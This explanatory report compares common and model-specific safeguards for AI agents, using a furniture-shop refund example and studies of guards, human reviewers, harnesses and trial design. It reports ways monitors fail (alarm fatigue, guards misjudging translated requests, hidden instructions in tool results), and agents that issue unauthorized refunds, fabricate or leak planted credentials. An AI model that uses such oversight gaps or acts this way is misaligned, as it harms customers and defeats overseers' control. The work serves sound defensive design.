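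Even so, the detector makes review worthwhile for A. A flagged proposal from A has a 22 percent chance of being wrong, far above the 4.0 percent threshold. Reviewing A's alarms, about 126 a month, would take the supervisor a little over four hours and save the shop about $660 after the cost of that time. Reviewing all 2,000 of A's proposals would lose about $1,500. For B, the supervisor would spend seven and a half hours on 228 alarms and save about $3,800, compared with $2,100 from reviewing everything. Leaving aside the cost of running the detector, the shop can use the same procedure for both models, which weakens the case for tailoring. But these figures assume the supervisor still stops half of the wrongful refunds when most alarms are false.

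### Reviewers who stop looking

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily. Both lower r, so an operator can reduce protection by asking for more reviews.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for a coding agent. He treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which, with a perfect reviewer, justifies escalating any action with more than about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. His simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 actions and then became steadily less reliable. When the guard escalated 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 percent when it escalated everything. Because Turan built the reviewer's fatigue into the simulation, the result shows only that too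 much review could be harmful, not how much real people can review before that happens.

Real reviewers change with experience, though the reason is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4 percent in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation but had no measure of code quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less.

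Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because every command was clearly dangerous. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed, so combining the two would have stopped 943.

Approval prompts can also hide the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had let actions run without approval and 31 in which the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

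More effort from reviewers doesn't always expose defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An operator should therefore judge a review screen by how many planted errors people catch rather than by their confidence.

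Systems with similar error rates can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work, and the other needed 29.6 percent. The second system may have needed less review because its errors were easier to pick out.

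### Telling reviewers where a model fails

An operator that has measured a model's failure profile could share it with the people who check the model's work. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this with 225 online workers in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Each worker judged whether 30 hotel reviews were fake, or classified 30 satellite images or 30 bird photographs. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw warnings on the ten items where the AI was weakest, such as a note that it often confused two kinds of woodpecker. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, which let the researchers control its errors.

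People who saw the warnings did better than people working alone on the fake reviews and the woodpeckers, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall, on any of the three tasks, than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, an example of automation bias. The warnings removed that deficit. On the fake reviews, the warnings didn't help people correct the AI where it was weak. Someone who knows that the AI is probably wrong still needs a way to find the right answer. Cabrera and colleagues attribute the gain over people working alone on this task mainly to greater reliance on the AI for the other reviews.

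Later results with language models are mixed. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people when to rely on an AI, which improved their accuracy at classifying images but not at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They found that the model did have weak areas, but automatic methods did not find them reliably. In a new study, teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but did not improve the accuracy of the person and the model together.

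Better models may also have fewer patterns of failure to teach supervisors about. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, covering 37.6 percent of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2 percent. A supervisor could easily remember the one type that GPT-4o often got wrong, but most of its errors were on other types of problem.

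People may also react more to how often a model fails than to whether it fails on easy or hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of diagrams. People who saw more errors used it less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

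A general warning that model B issues wrongful refunds would probably do little to help the shop. Showing the delivery date and returns deadline beside each flagged refund is more promising, because the supervisor could use them to check the decision.

### Guards with their own failure profiles

Models that review an agent's actions, often called guards, have failure profiles of their own. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) gave 19 guards 1,220 agent actions that were already labelled safe or unsafe. They translated the user's request into up to five languages and changed nothing else, so a guard had no good reason to change its decision.

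| Guard | Safe actions blocked (English) | Unsafe actions missed (English) | Largest significant change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 2.3% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (three languages) | 7.2% | 1.2% | None |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | 2.3% | Blocked 5.0 points more safe actions in Amharic |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | 46.0% | Missed 7.4 points more unsafe actions in Amharic |

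Medium-sized open models tended to block more safe actions after translation, and all the significant increases in missed attacks came from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Four guards built specifically to judge agents changed their decisions more after translation than general models of similar size did. In one extreme case, one of these guards, TS-Guard, blocked 12 percent of the actions for a Paris hotel request in English and 92 percent when the request was in Turkish.

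Gemini's decisions were stable, but they also stayed the same when the researchers removed the user's request, so on this test it relied only on the rest of the log. The furniture shop needs a guard that can tell whether the customer asked for a refund, and this test can't show whether Gemini would do that well. Gemini also produced the translations, but that probably doesn't explain its stability, since it made the same decisions without the request.

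The differences between the guards' English results are much larger than the effects of translation. If these rates applied to model A's proposals, about 55 percent of Gemini's alarms would be correct, compared with 4 percent of Nemotron 3.5's. However, the test used attacks hidden in material that agents read, and a guard that recognizes those may still miss an ordinary mistake by the agent about the returns policy. The shop should measure each guard on its own agent's wrongful refunds, in every language its customers use, and recalculate the thresholds from those results. It should repeat these measurements when the guard's version changes, even if the agent's has not.

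## Testing tailored safeguards against a common set

An operator that has measured its models, guards and supervisor can predict which safeguards should suit which model, but only a trial can show whether the prediction is right. The published trials come close to the comparison an operator needs, but most leave out one of its arms.

### Three guardrails on six models

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios from six kinds of office work, including customer service, email and calendars. Everything worked as it should in 398 scenarios, while in the other 182, tools returned errors, incomplete data, several plausible matches or hidden instructions. Each model ran in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, three ready-made software frameworks for building harnesses. A run counted as correct only if both the answer and the sequence of tool calls were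 right.

The team sorted failures into five types. One is omitting a required call, as when an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. The table gives the results in LlamaIndex; results in the other two frameworks were similar.

| Model | Correct | Required call missing | Call repeated | Wrong tool | Bad parameters | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 1.2% |
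| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 52.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8% | 57.2% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1% | 55.4% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 38.8% | 29.5% | 23.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The last five columns are shares of each model's failures. Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models leave out calls while weaker ones repeat calls or choose the wrong tool. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this pattern, because it was correct about as often as Qwen3-Max but had almost the same mix of failures as GPT-5.2 Pro. Both GPT models come from OpenAI, so shared training may explain the mix better than ability does, though one pair of models can't establish this. An operator shouldn't guess a model's error mix from its general ability.

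The team then compared two defences. One added safety instructions to the prompt. The other applied three guardrails to each proposed tool call: one checked the arguments, one looked for a required call that the agent had skipped, and one flagged redundant or irrelevant calls. An agent that failed a check got feedback and up to two retries. If the retries also failed, the harness blocked the call and alerted a person.

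The instructions raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but barely affected the strongest models, and GPT-5.2 Pro's score fell by 0.3. The guardrails helped all six models, by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 (DeepSeek). The effect of each defence therefore depends on the model, but only the variation in the instructions' effect would change an operator's decision, because the guardrails are worth keeping even for GPT-5.2 Pro, which they help least.

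The error mixes suggest a similar conclusion, since a missing call was the most common failure for every model. An operator who could run only one check would probably start with the same one for all six. However, the team tested the three guardrails together, so the results don't show which guardrail helped which model. GPT-5.2 Pro had the largest share of missing calls but gained the least, which would be surprising if the check for missing calls worked equally well on every model. The team could have explained this by including a tailored arm, with different checks for different models, but did not.

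The study has other limits for operators. The figures for recovered runs and false alarms come only from Claude Opus 4.5 in LlamaIndex, where the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt without guardrails, but chance should turn successes into failures about as often, and only 2 runs changed in that direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write the scenarios, graded the runs and powered the guardrails, so the guardrails may have steered agents towards behaviour that the grader scored highly. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, which sells one of the frameworks. The guardrails also used model calls and retries that the instructions didn't, so the two were not compared at equal compute.

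### A different best safeguard for each model

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) came closer to testing tailoring because it ran the same four conditions on each of four models. The table shows how often the agents carried out an unsafe action.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
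| Check of the agent's text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Check of the proposed tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Tool-call check, then a chance to revise the plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The last condition is the best common choice, with an average of 7.1 percent. Giving each model its best condition would lower the average to 6.0 percent. Most of that improvement comes from Claude, which did best with the check of its text. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it also tends not to make the tool call, while the other models' text is a poor guide to what they will do.

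The 1.1-point improvement is probably too optimistic, because it comes from picking the winners after seeing the results. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give an upper limit on how much this flatters the winner on average:

expected bias ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

where s is the standard error of one result and K is the number of options. The published rates fit about 250 runs per cell (Verma and colleagues state 400). At a rate of 6 percent, s is then about 1.5 points, and with four options the limit is 2.5 points. The real bias may be much smaller, but the limit is more than twice the apparent gain. Claude's two rates, 2.4 and 6.0 percent, would correspond to 6 and 15 unsafe runs. That difference is worth testing again, but it is too uncertain to justify replacing the tool-call check.

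The same instructions can also leave very different numbers of failures for other safeguards to catch. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake passwords and access keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents ordinary tasks such as writing a report or moving a project. They counted how often a planted credential ended up somewhere new.

| Runs that copied a credential | No added instructions | Brief reminder | Explicit rules | Rules with examples |
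|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

Which model gained most depends on whether the gain is measured as a share of errors removed or in percentage points. The most detailed instructions removed 92 percent of GPT-5.4's errors and 75 percent of DeepSeek's, but they lowered the error rate by 22 points for GPT-5.4 and 35 for DeepSeek. Points are the better measure for an operator who loses money on each leaked credential. On either measure, the detailed instructions were the best of the four options for all three models, so they belong in the common set. The case for adding a tailored safeguard depends on the error rate that remains, which is 1.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 26.9 percent for MiniMax.

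One candidate safeguard blocks the agent from writing credentials. In a pilot on DeepSeek that covered only tasks moving data out of a web browser, it lowered the share of unsafe runs from 79.5 to 51.3 percent. Nobody has tested it on MiniMax, which needs it more.

Li and colleagues also found that the route the data took mattered more than the model. On tasks an agent could complete without copying a credential, the route explained 62 percent of the variation by a rough statistical measure, and the model explained 32 percent. An operator with time for only one kind of tailoring might do better to fit its safeguards to the task than to the model.

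### Harnesses built around one model

There is more evidence about whole harnesses than about safeguards, and the effects of harnesses clearly depend on the model. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), the model Nemotron solved 88 software issues and Qwen solved 62 in one harness. In another harness, Nemotron solved 79 and Qwen solved 101 from the same set of issues.

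Such an interaction doesn't guarantee a large benefit from matching. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. They used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with one shared harness, the tailored choices raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, from a base of roughly a quarter. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, hardly changed. Because the test tasks played no part in the choice, this estimate is fairer than one based on the harnesses that turned out best on those same tasks.

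Building a harness for a model can achieve much more than choosing from a list. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a strong model study the failures of three small models on seven business tasks and rewrite their harnesses. Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task. On a budget-approval task, Gemma 4's score rose from 75.0 to 98.3 percent with a fixed plan, fewer tools and a check that blocked duplicate messages to the same person. Yang and colleagues conclude that no harness suits every model and that each new small model needs its own search. But they compared the rewritten harnesses with a generic one, so part of the gain could come from improvements that would have helped any model.

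Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, tested that possibility by moving harnesses between models. Their agents had to repair security flaws in software, and the two Gemma models failed in opposite ways. Gemma-4-31B hit a limit before submitting a repair in 45 percent of its runs, mostly because it kept repeating commands. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B stopped too early, typically after 16 steps, with a wrong repair or none. The harness for Gemma-4-31B interrupts it after three repeated commands and lets it restart with a note to itself. The harness for Gemma-4-E4B instructs it not to finish until a tool has confirmed the repair.

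Gemma-4-31B's success rate rose by 32.2 points with a harness that Claude Opus 5.5 built for it, and by 24.5 points with one that Muse Glimmer built for itself. The 7.7-point difference may not be due to tailoring, because Muse Glimmer may be a weaker builder than Claude. The table holds the builder constant by comparing only harnesses that Muse Glimmer built.

| Change in success rate | Harness built for this model | Harness built for Muse Glimmer |
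|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +26.7 points | +24.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.8 points | −12.2 points |

Nearly all of Gemma's gain came from having a better harness rather than one fitted to it, and the remaining 2.2 points could be chance. Fit mattered a great deal for GPT-OSS-120B, which did worse with the borrowed harness than with the basic one. Without testing the borrowed harness, this difference between the models would not have been visible.

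These gains don't carry over directly to safeguards, because a harness also gives a model tools and information. Tian and colleagues removed parts of a planning agent's harness one at a time. Removing the parts that enforced rules, such as hard blocks and a check before finishing, mostly made no measurable difference. The improvement came from a running record of the agent's progress and a file of lessons from earlier runs. They measured the quality of travel plans, so the study can't show whether the blocks prevented harm.

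### Accommodating a model or repairing the harness

Some failures that look like a model's fault are faults in the harness. In *ECDYSIS*, Yue, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that accommodate one model's weakness from changes that repair the harness for every model. Suppose model B keeps misjudging customers' photographs of damaged lamps. If the furniture shop removes the agent's ability to refund damaged lamps, it accommodates B, but customers served by a more capable model lose a legitimate option. If the photographs reached B at too low a resolution, the shop can repair the harness by sending them at a higher one.

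Yue and colleagues compared three ways of automatically improving a harness, each starting from the same hand-tuned version. They sorted the resulting changes themselves, which may have biased the sorting.

| Method | Changes that accommodated one model | Average accuracy over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | – | 60.2% |
| Fix each failure separately | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Look for failures that recur across tasks | 75.6% | 64.6% |
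| Look for recurring failures, then debate the cause | 45.5% | 69.6% |

Fixing failures one by one did no better than leaving the harness alone. Pooling failures raised accuracy but also raised the share of accommodating changes, since a model's own weakness can also recur across many tasks. The share of accommodating changes therefore doesn't predict accuracy by itself. Adding a debate, in which models in separate roles proposed and criticized explanations before anyone changed the code, gave the best result on both measures.

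An operator can check its diagnosis by trying the change on a second model. If both models improve, the change is probably a repair and can go into the common set.

### What developers do now

Developers already fit some settings to particular models. A sample configuration for the coding tool Aider, which Glama reproduces, notes that the default format for editing files depends on the model. Lbath and colleagues found a related problem with GPT-OSS-120B, which kept corrupting files until its harness included a tool for applying edits. Cursor also set separate baselines for tool errors, and Anthropic added resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both in response to measured behaviour. Most of these adjustments help a model finish its work. Public documentation is harder to find for rules that loosen or tighten a permission because of one model's error rate.

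Other common tools make tailoring harder because they change the model during use. GitHub's *Model Alias Format Specification* requires its workflow software to try alternative models, in a fixed order, when the preferred one is unavailable. Nous Research's *configuring models* describes agent software that also has automatic fallbacks and lets users switch models mid-session. LiteLLM's *Recommended Configurations* are for software that sends requests to cheaper or more expensive models, sometimes from different companies. By default, they leave off the setting that would keep a whole session on one model. A safeguard tailored to the model that began a conversation could therefore end up supervising a different model.

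### The missing trial

A fair trial needs to compare the common set with a set tailored to the model and a set tailored to a different model. All three should use the same resources to run. Otherwise, greater effort alone could explain a better result, as it could in the trials that the Cochrane review pooled.

Suppose the output check and the supervisor's approval cost the same, each stops half of the errors it targets, and the furniture shop can afford only one. A wrongful refund costs $60 and a false statement costs $20.

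| Harm avoided per month | Output check | Supervisor's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $2,700 | $900 |
| Model B | $1,500 | $4,500 |

If the shop ran both models, each on 10,000 conversations a month, tailoring would avoid $7,200 of harm. The best common choice, approval for both, would avoid $5,400. But if a wrongful refund also cost only $20, approval would be worth $300 with A and $1,500 with B. The output check would then be better for A and equally good for B, so using it for both would avoid as much harm as tailoring, even though the models' failure profiles would differ as much as before. The trial therefore has to measure harm as well as count errors, and it has to compare tailoring with the best common set available.

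The benefit of fit is the average advantage of a model's own set over the other model's set:

benefit of fit = ½ × [(A with A's set − A with B's set) + (B with B's set − B with A's set)]

Each set counts once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a set that is better by the same amount for every model adds nothing to the benefit of fit. In the example with $60 refunds, the benefit of fit is $2,400 a month per model.

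| Result | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Own set beats both the common set and the other model's set | Tailor |
| Own set and the other model's set both beat the common set by similar amounts | Adopt the better of the two as the new common set |
| Own set does no better than the common set | Keep the common set |
| Own set does worse than the common set | Look for errors in the profile or overfitting to the test tasks |

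### Why interactions need so much data

A trial large enough to show that a safeguard works may be far too small to show that it works better on one model than another. Suppose a trial has N runs, half with the safeguard and half without, and the results have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To compare the effect on two models, the shop has to divide the same runs into four groups and subtract one model's effect from the other's. The standard error doubles:

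√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

If the difference between the models is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times as hard to distinguish from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the trial needs 16 times (4²) as many runs.

Suppose a check lowers the failure rate from 3 to 2 percent on average. About 7,600 conversations would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. If the reduction is really 1.25 percentage points with one model and 0.75 with the other, detecting that half-point difference would take about 122,000 conversations. That is a year of the shop's traffic, and the models would probably be out of date before the trial ended.

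Large differences take far fewer trials to detect. In the shop's example, if model A failed in 1.65 percent of conversations with the output check and 2.85 percent with the supervisor's approval, about 2,400 conversations in each arm would usually be enough to detect the difference. In the study by Verma and colleagues, it would take about 480 runs per condition to confirm the gap between Claude's two results, nearly twice as many as they seem to have had. It makes sense to start with the models whose profiles differ most, and to give up on tailoring where only a small difference is plausible.

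The shop could run the trial as follows.

1. Use one batch of tasks to choose the tailored sets and a fresh batch to test them. Write down the sets, the costs assigned to each error and the main comparison before the test begins.

2. Run the same tasks in every arm. This removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. Oversample proposed refunds, as in the profile tests.

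3. Match the arms on running costs, including the supervisor's time and extra model calls. Report false alarms and unfinished work as part of the harm.

4. Have people grade the results without seeing the model's name or the arm. If a model grades them, it should not be the one that runs the safeguards.

5. Count every kind of failure. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), moving the model GLM to another harness cut the share of runs in which it acted too early from 66 to 29 percent. But in 37 percent of runs it now took no action at all, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

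6. Calculate the uncertainty by task, as when measuring a profile.

Because a supervisor's attention varies over a shift, the shop should assign whole shifts to an arm at random and mix in planted errors.

### The case for one set

The most obvious argument for a common set of safeguards is that it is easier to maintain. Ten models with their own safeguards need ten sets of tests, and the work has to be repeated for each new version. Automation has made part of this work cheap. Lbath and colleagues spent about $22 on the model that designed Gemma-4-31B's harness, and Yang and colleagues recovered their $20 search budget after an average of 13 runs. But software could score the tasks in both cases. No program can reliably decide whether an agent has misstated a returns policy in a new way, so people would have to label many of the shop's results. Tailored safeguards are therefore easiest to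 maintain for errors that show up clearly in a database or log.

Overfitting to past errors is a more serious concern. Over two builds, Lbath and colleagues' screening tests rejected the proposed changes in 17 of 22 rounds, and several proposals lowered success by more than 30 points. One promising change included a new tool that failed in 590 of 611 calls. A strong model made these proposals after reading the failed runs in detail, and a manager reacting to last week's incident is unlikely to do better. Testing on fresh tasks catches much of this overfitting. It can't catch an error that is absent from both the original and fresh tasks, but a common set of safeguards built from old incidents has the same weakness.

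The case for a common set is stronger when failures are rare and serious, because the shop can't run enough tests to justify exempting any model. This is a reason not to use a model's profile to remove protection, but the shop can still add protection where a model is known to be weak.

Model switching creates a subtler risk when the protection comes from the model rather than the safeguard. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested gates that block attacks passing between cooperating agents. In one attack through the agents' shared memory, the gate blocked 20 runs with GPT-5 and 11 with Qwen. It blocked none with Llama, yet nothing leaked, because the model itself rejected the attack. *ChannelGuard* calls this "borrowed safety". An operator who looked only at the outcome would credit the gate, and one who noticed that the gate blocked nothing might remove it. Either response could leave the system exposed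 when a fallback brings in another model. Safeguards for fallbacks, like those for routed requests, therefore need to be chosen after the model.

However, a common set can do harm. The interruptions that Vasudev and colleagues tested, for example, did far more harm to MiniMax than to GLM. If the shop applied every safeguard that any model needed, it would have to run all the checks and accept all the false alarms with every model. A common set works best for safeguards that add little overhead and do nothing unless something goes wrong. The interruption after repeated commands is a good candidate. It helped Gemma-4-31B escape its loops, and removing it from Gemma-4-E4B's harness made no measurable difference.

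### A common set plus additions that expire

The objections mostly apply to replacing the common set, so a reasonable compromise is to keep it and add a few temporary safeguards for particular models. The common set contains the permissions, the fixed rule checks, repairs to the harness, and anything that guards against irreversible harm. Accommodations for one model go on a separate list.

Each safeguard added to the common set needs a record of the error it targets, the model version and harness in which the team measured that error, the test that supported adding it, its running cost and the person responsible for it. It also needs an expiry date, when it ends unless someone renews it with new evidence. Without expiry dates, added safeguards tend to accumulate, because removing one feels risky and nobody remembers what it was for.

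After switching to a new version, the shop could keep each added safeguard for 60 days while it tests the new version with and without that safeguard. A safeguard against a serious error should stay until the test is finished, even if that takes longer.

| Addition | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: output check on every reply | 18 fabrications in 1,000 test conversations | 60 days after a new version, unless a test renews it |
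| Model B: supervisor reviews refunds that a detector flags | 15 unauthorized actions in 1,000 test conversations | The same, or earlier if planted errors show that the supervisor misses most of them |
| Fallback model with no profile: both of the above | No test results | When the shop has measured the model |

At renewal, the shop should also try each addition on its other models. If the output check is also worth using with model B, the shop moves it into the common set and removes its expiry date.
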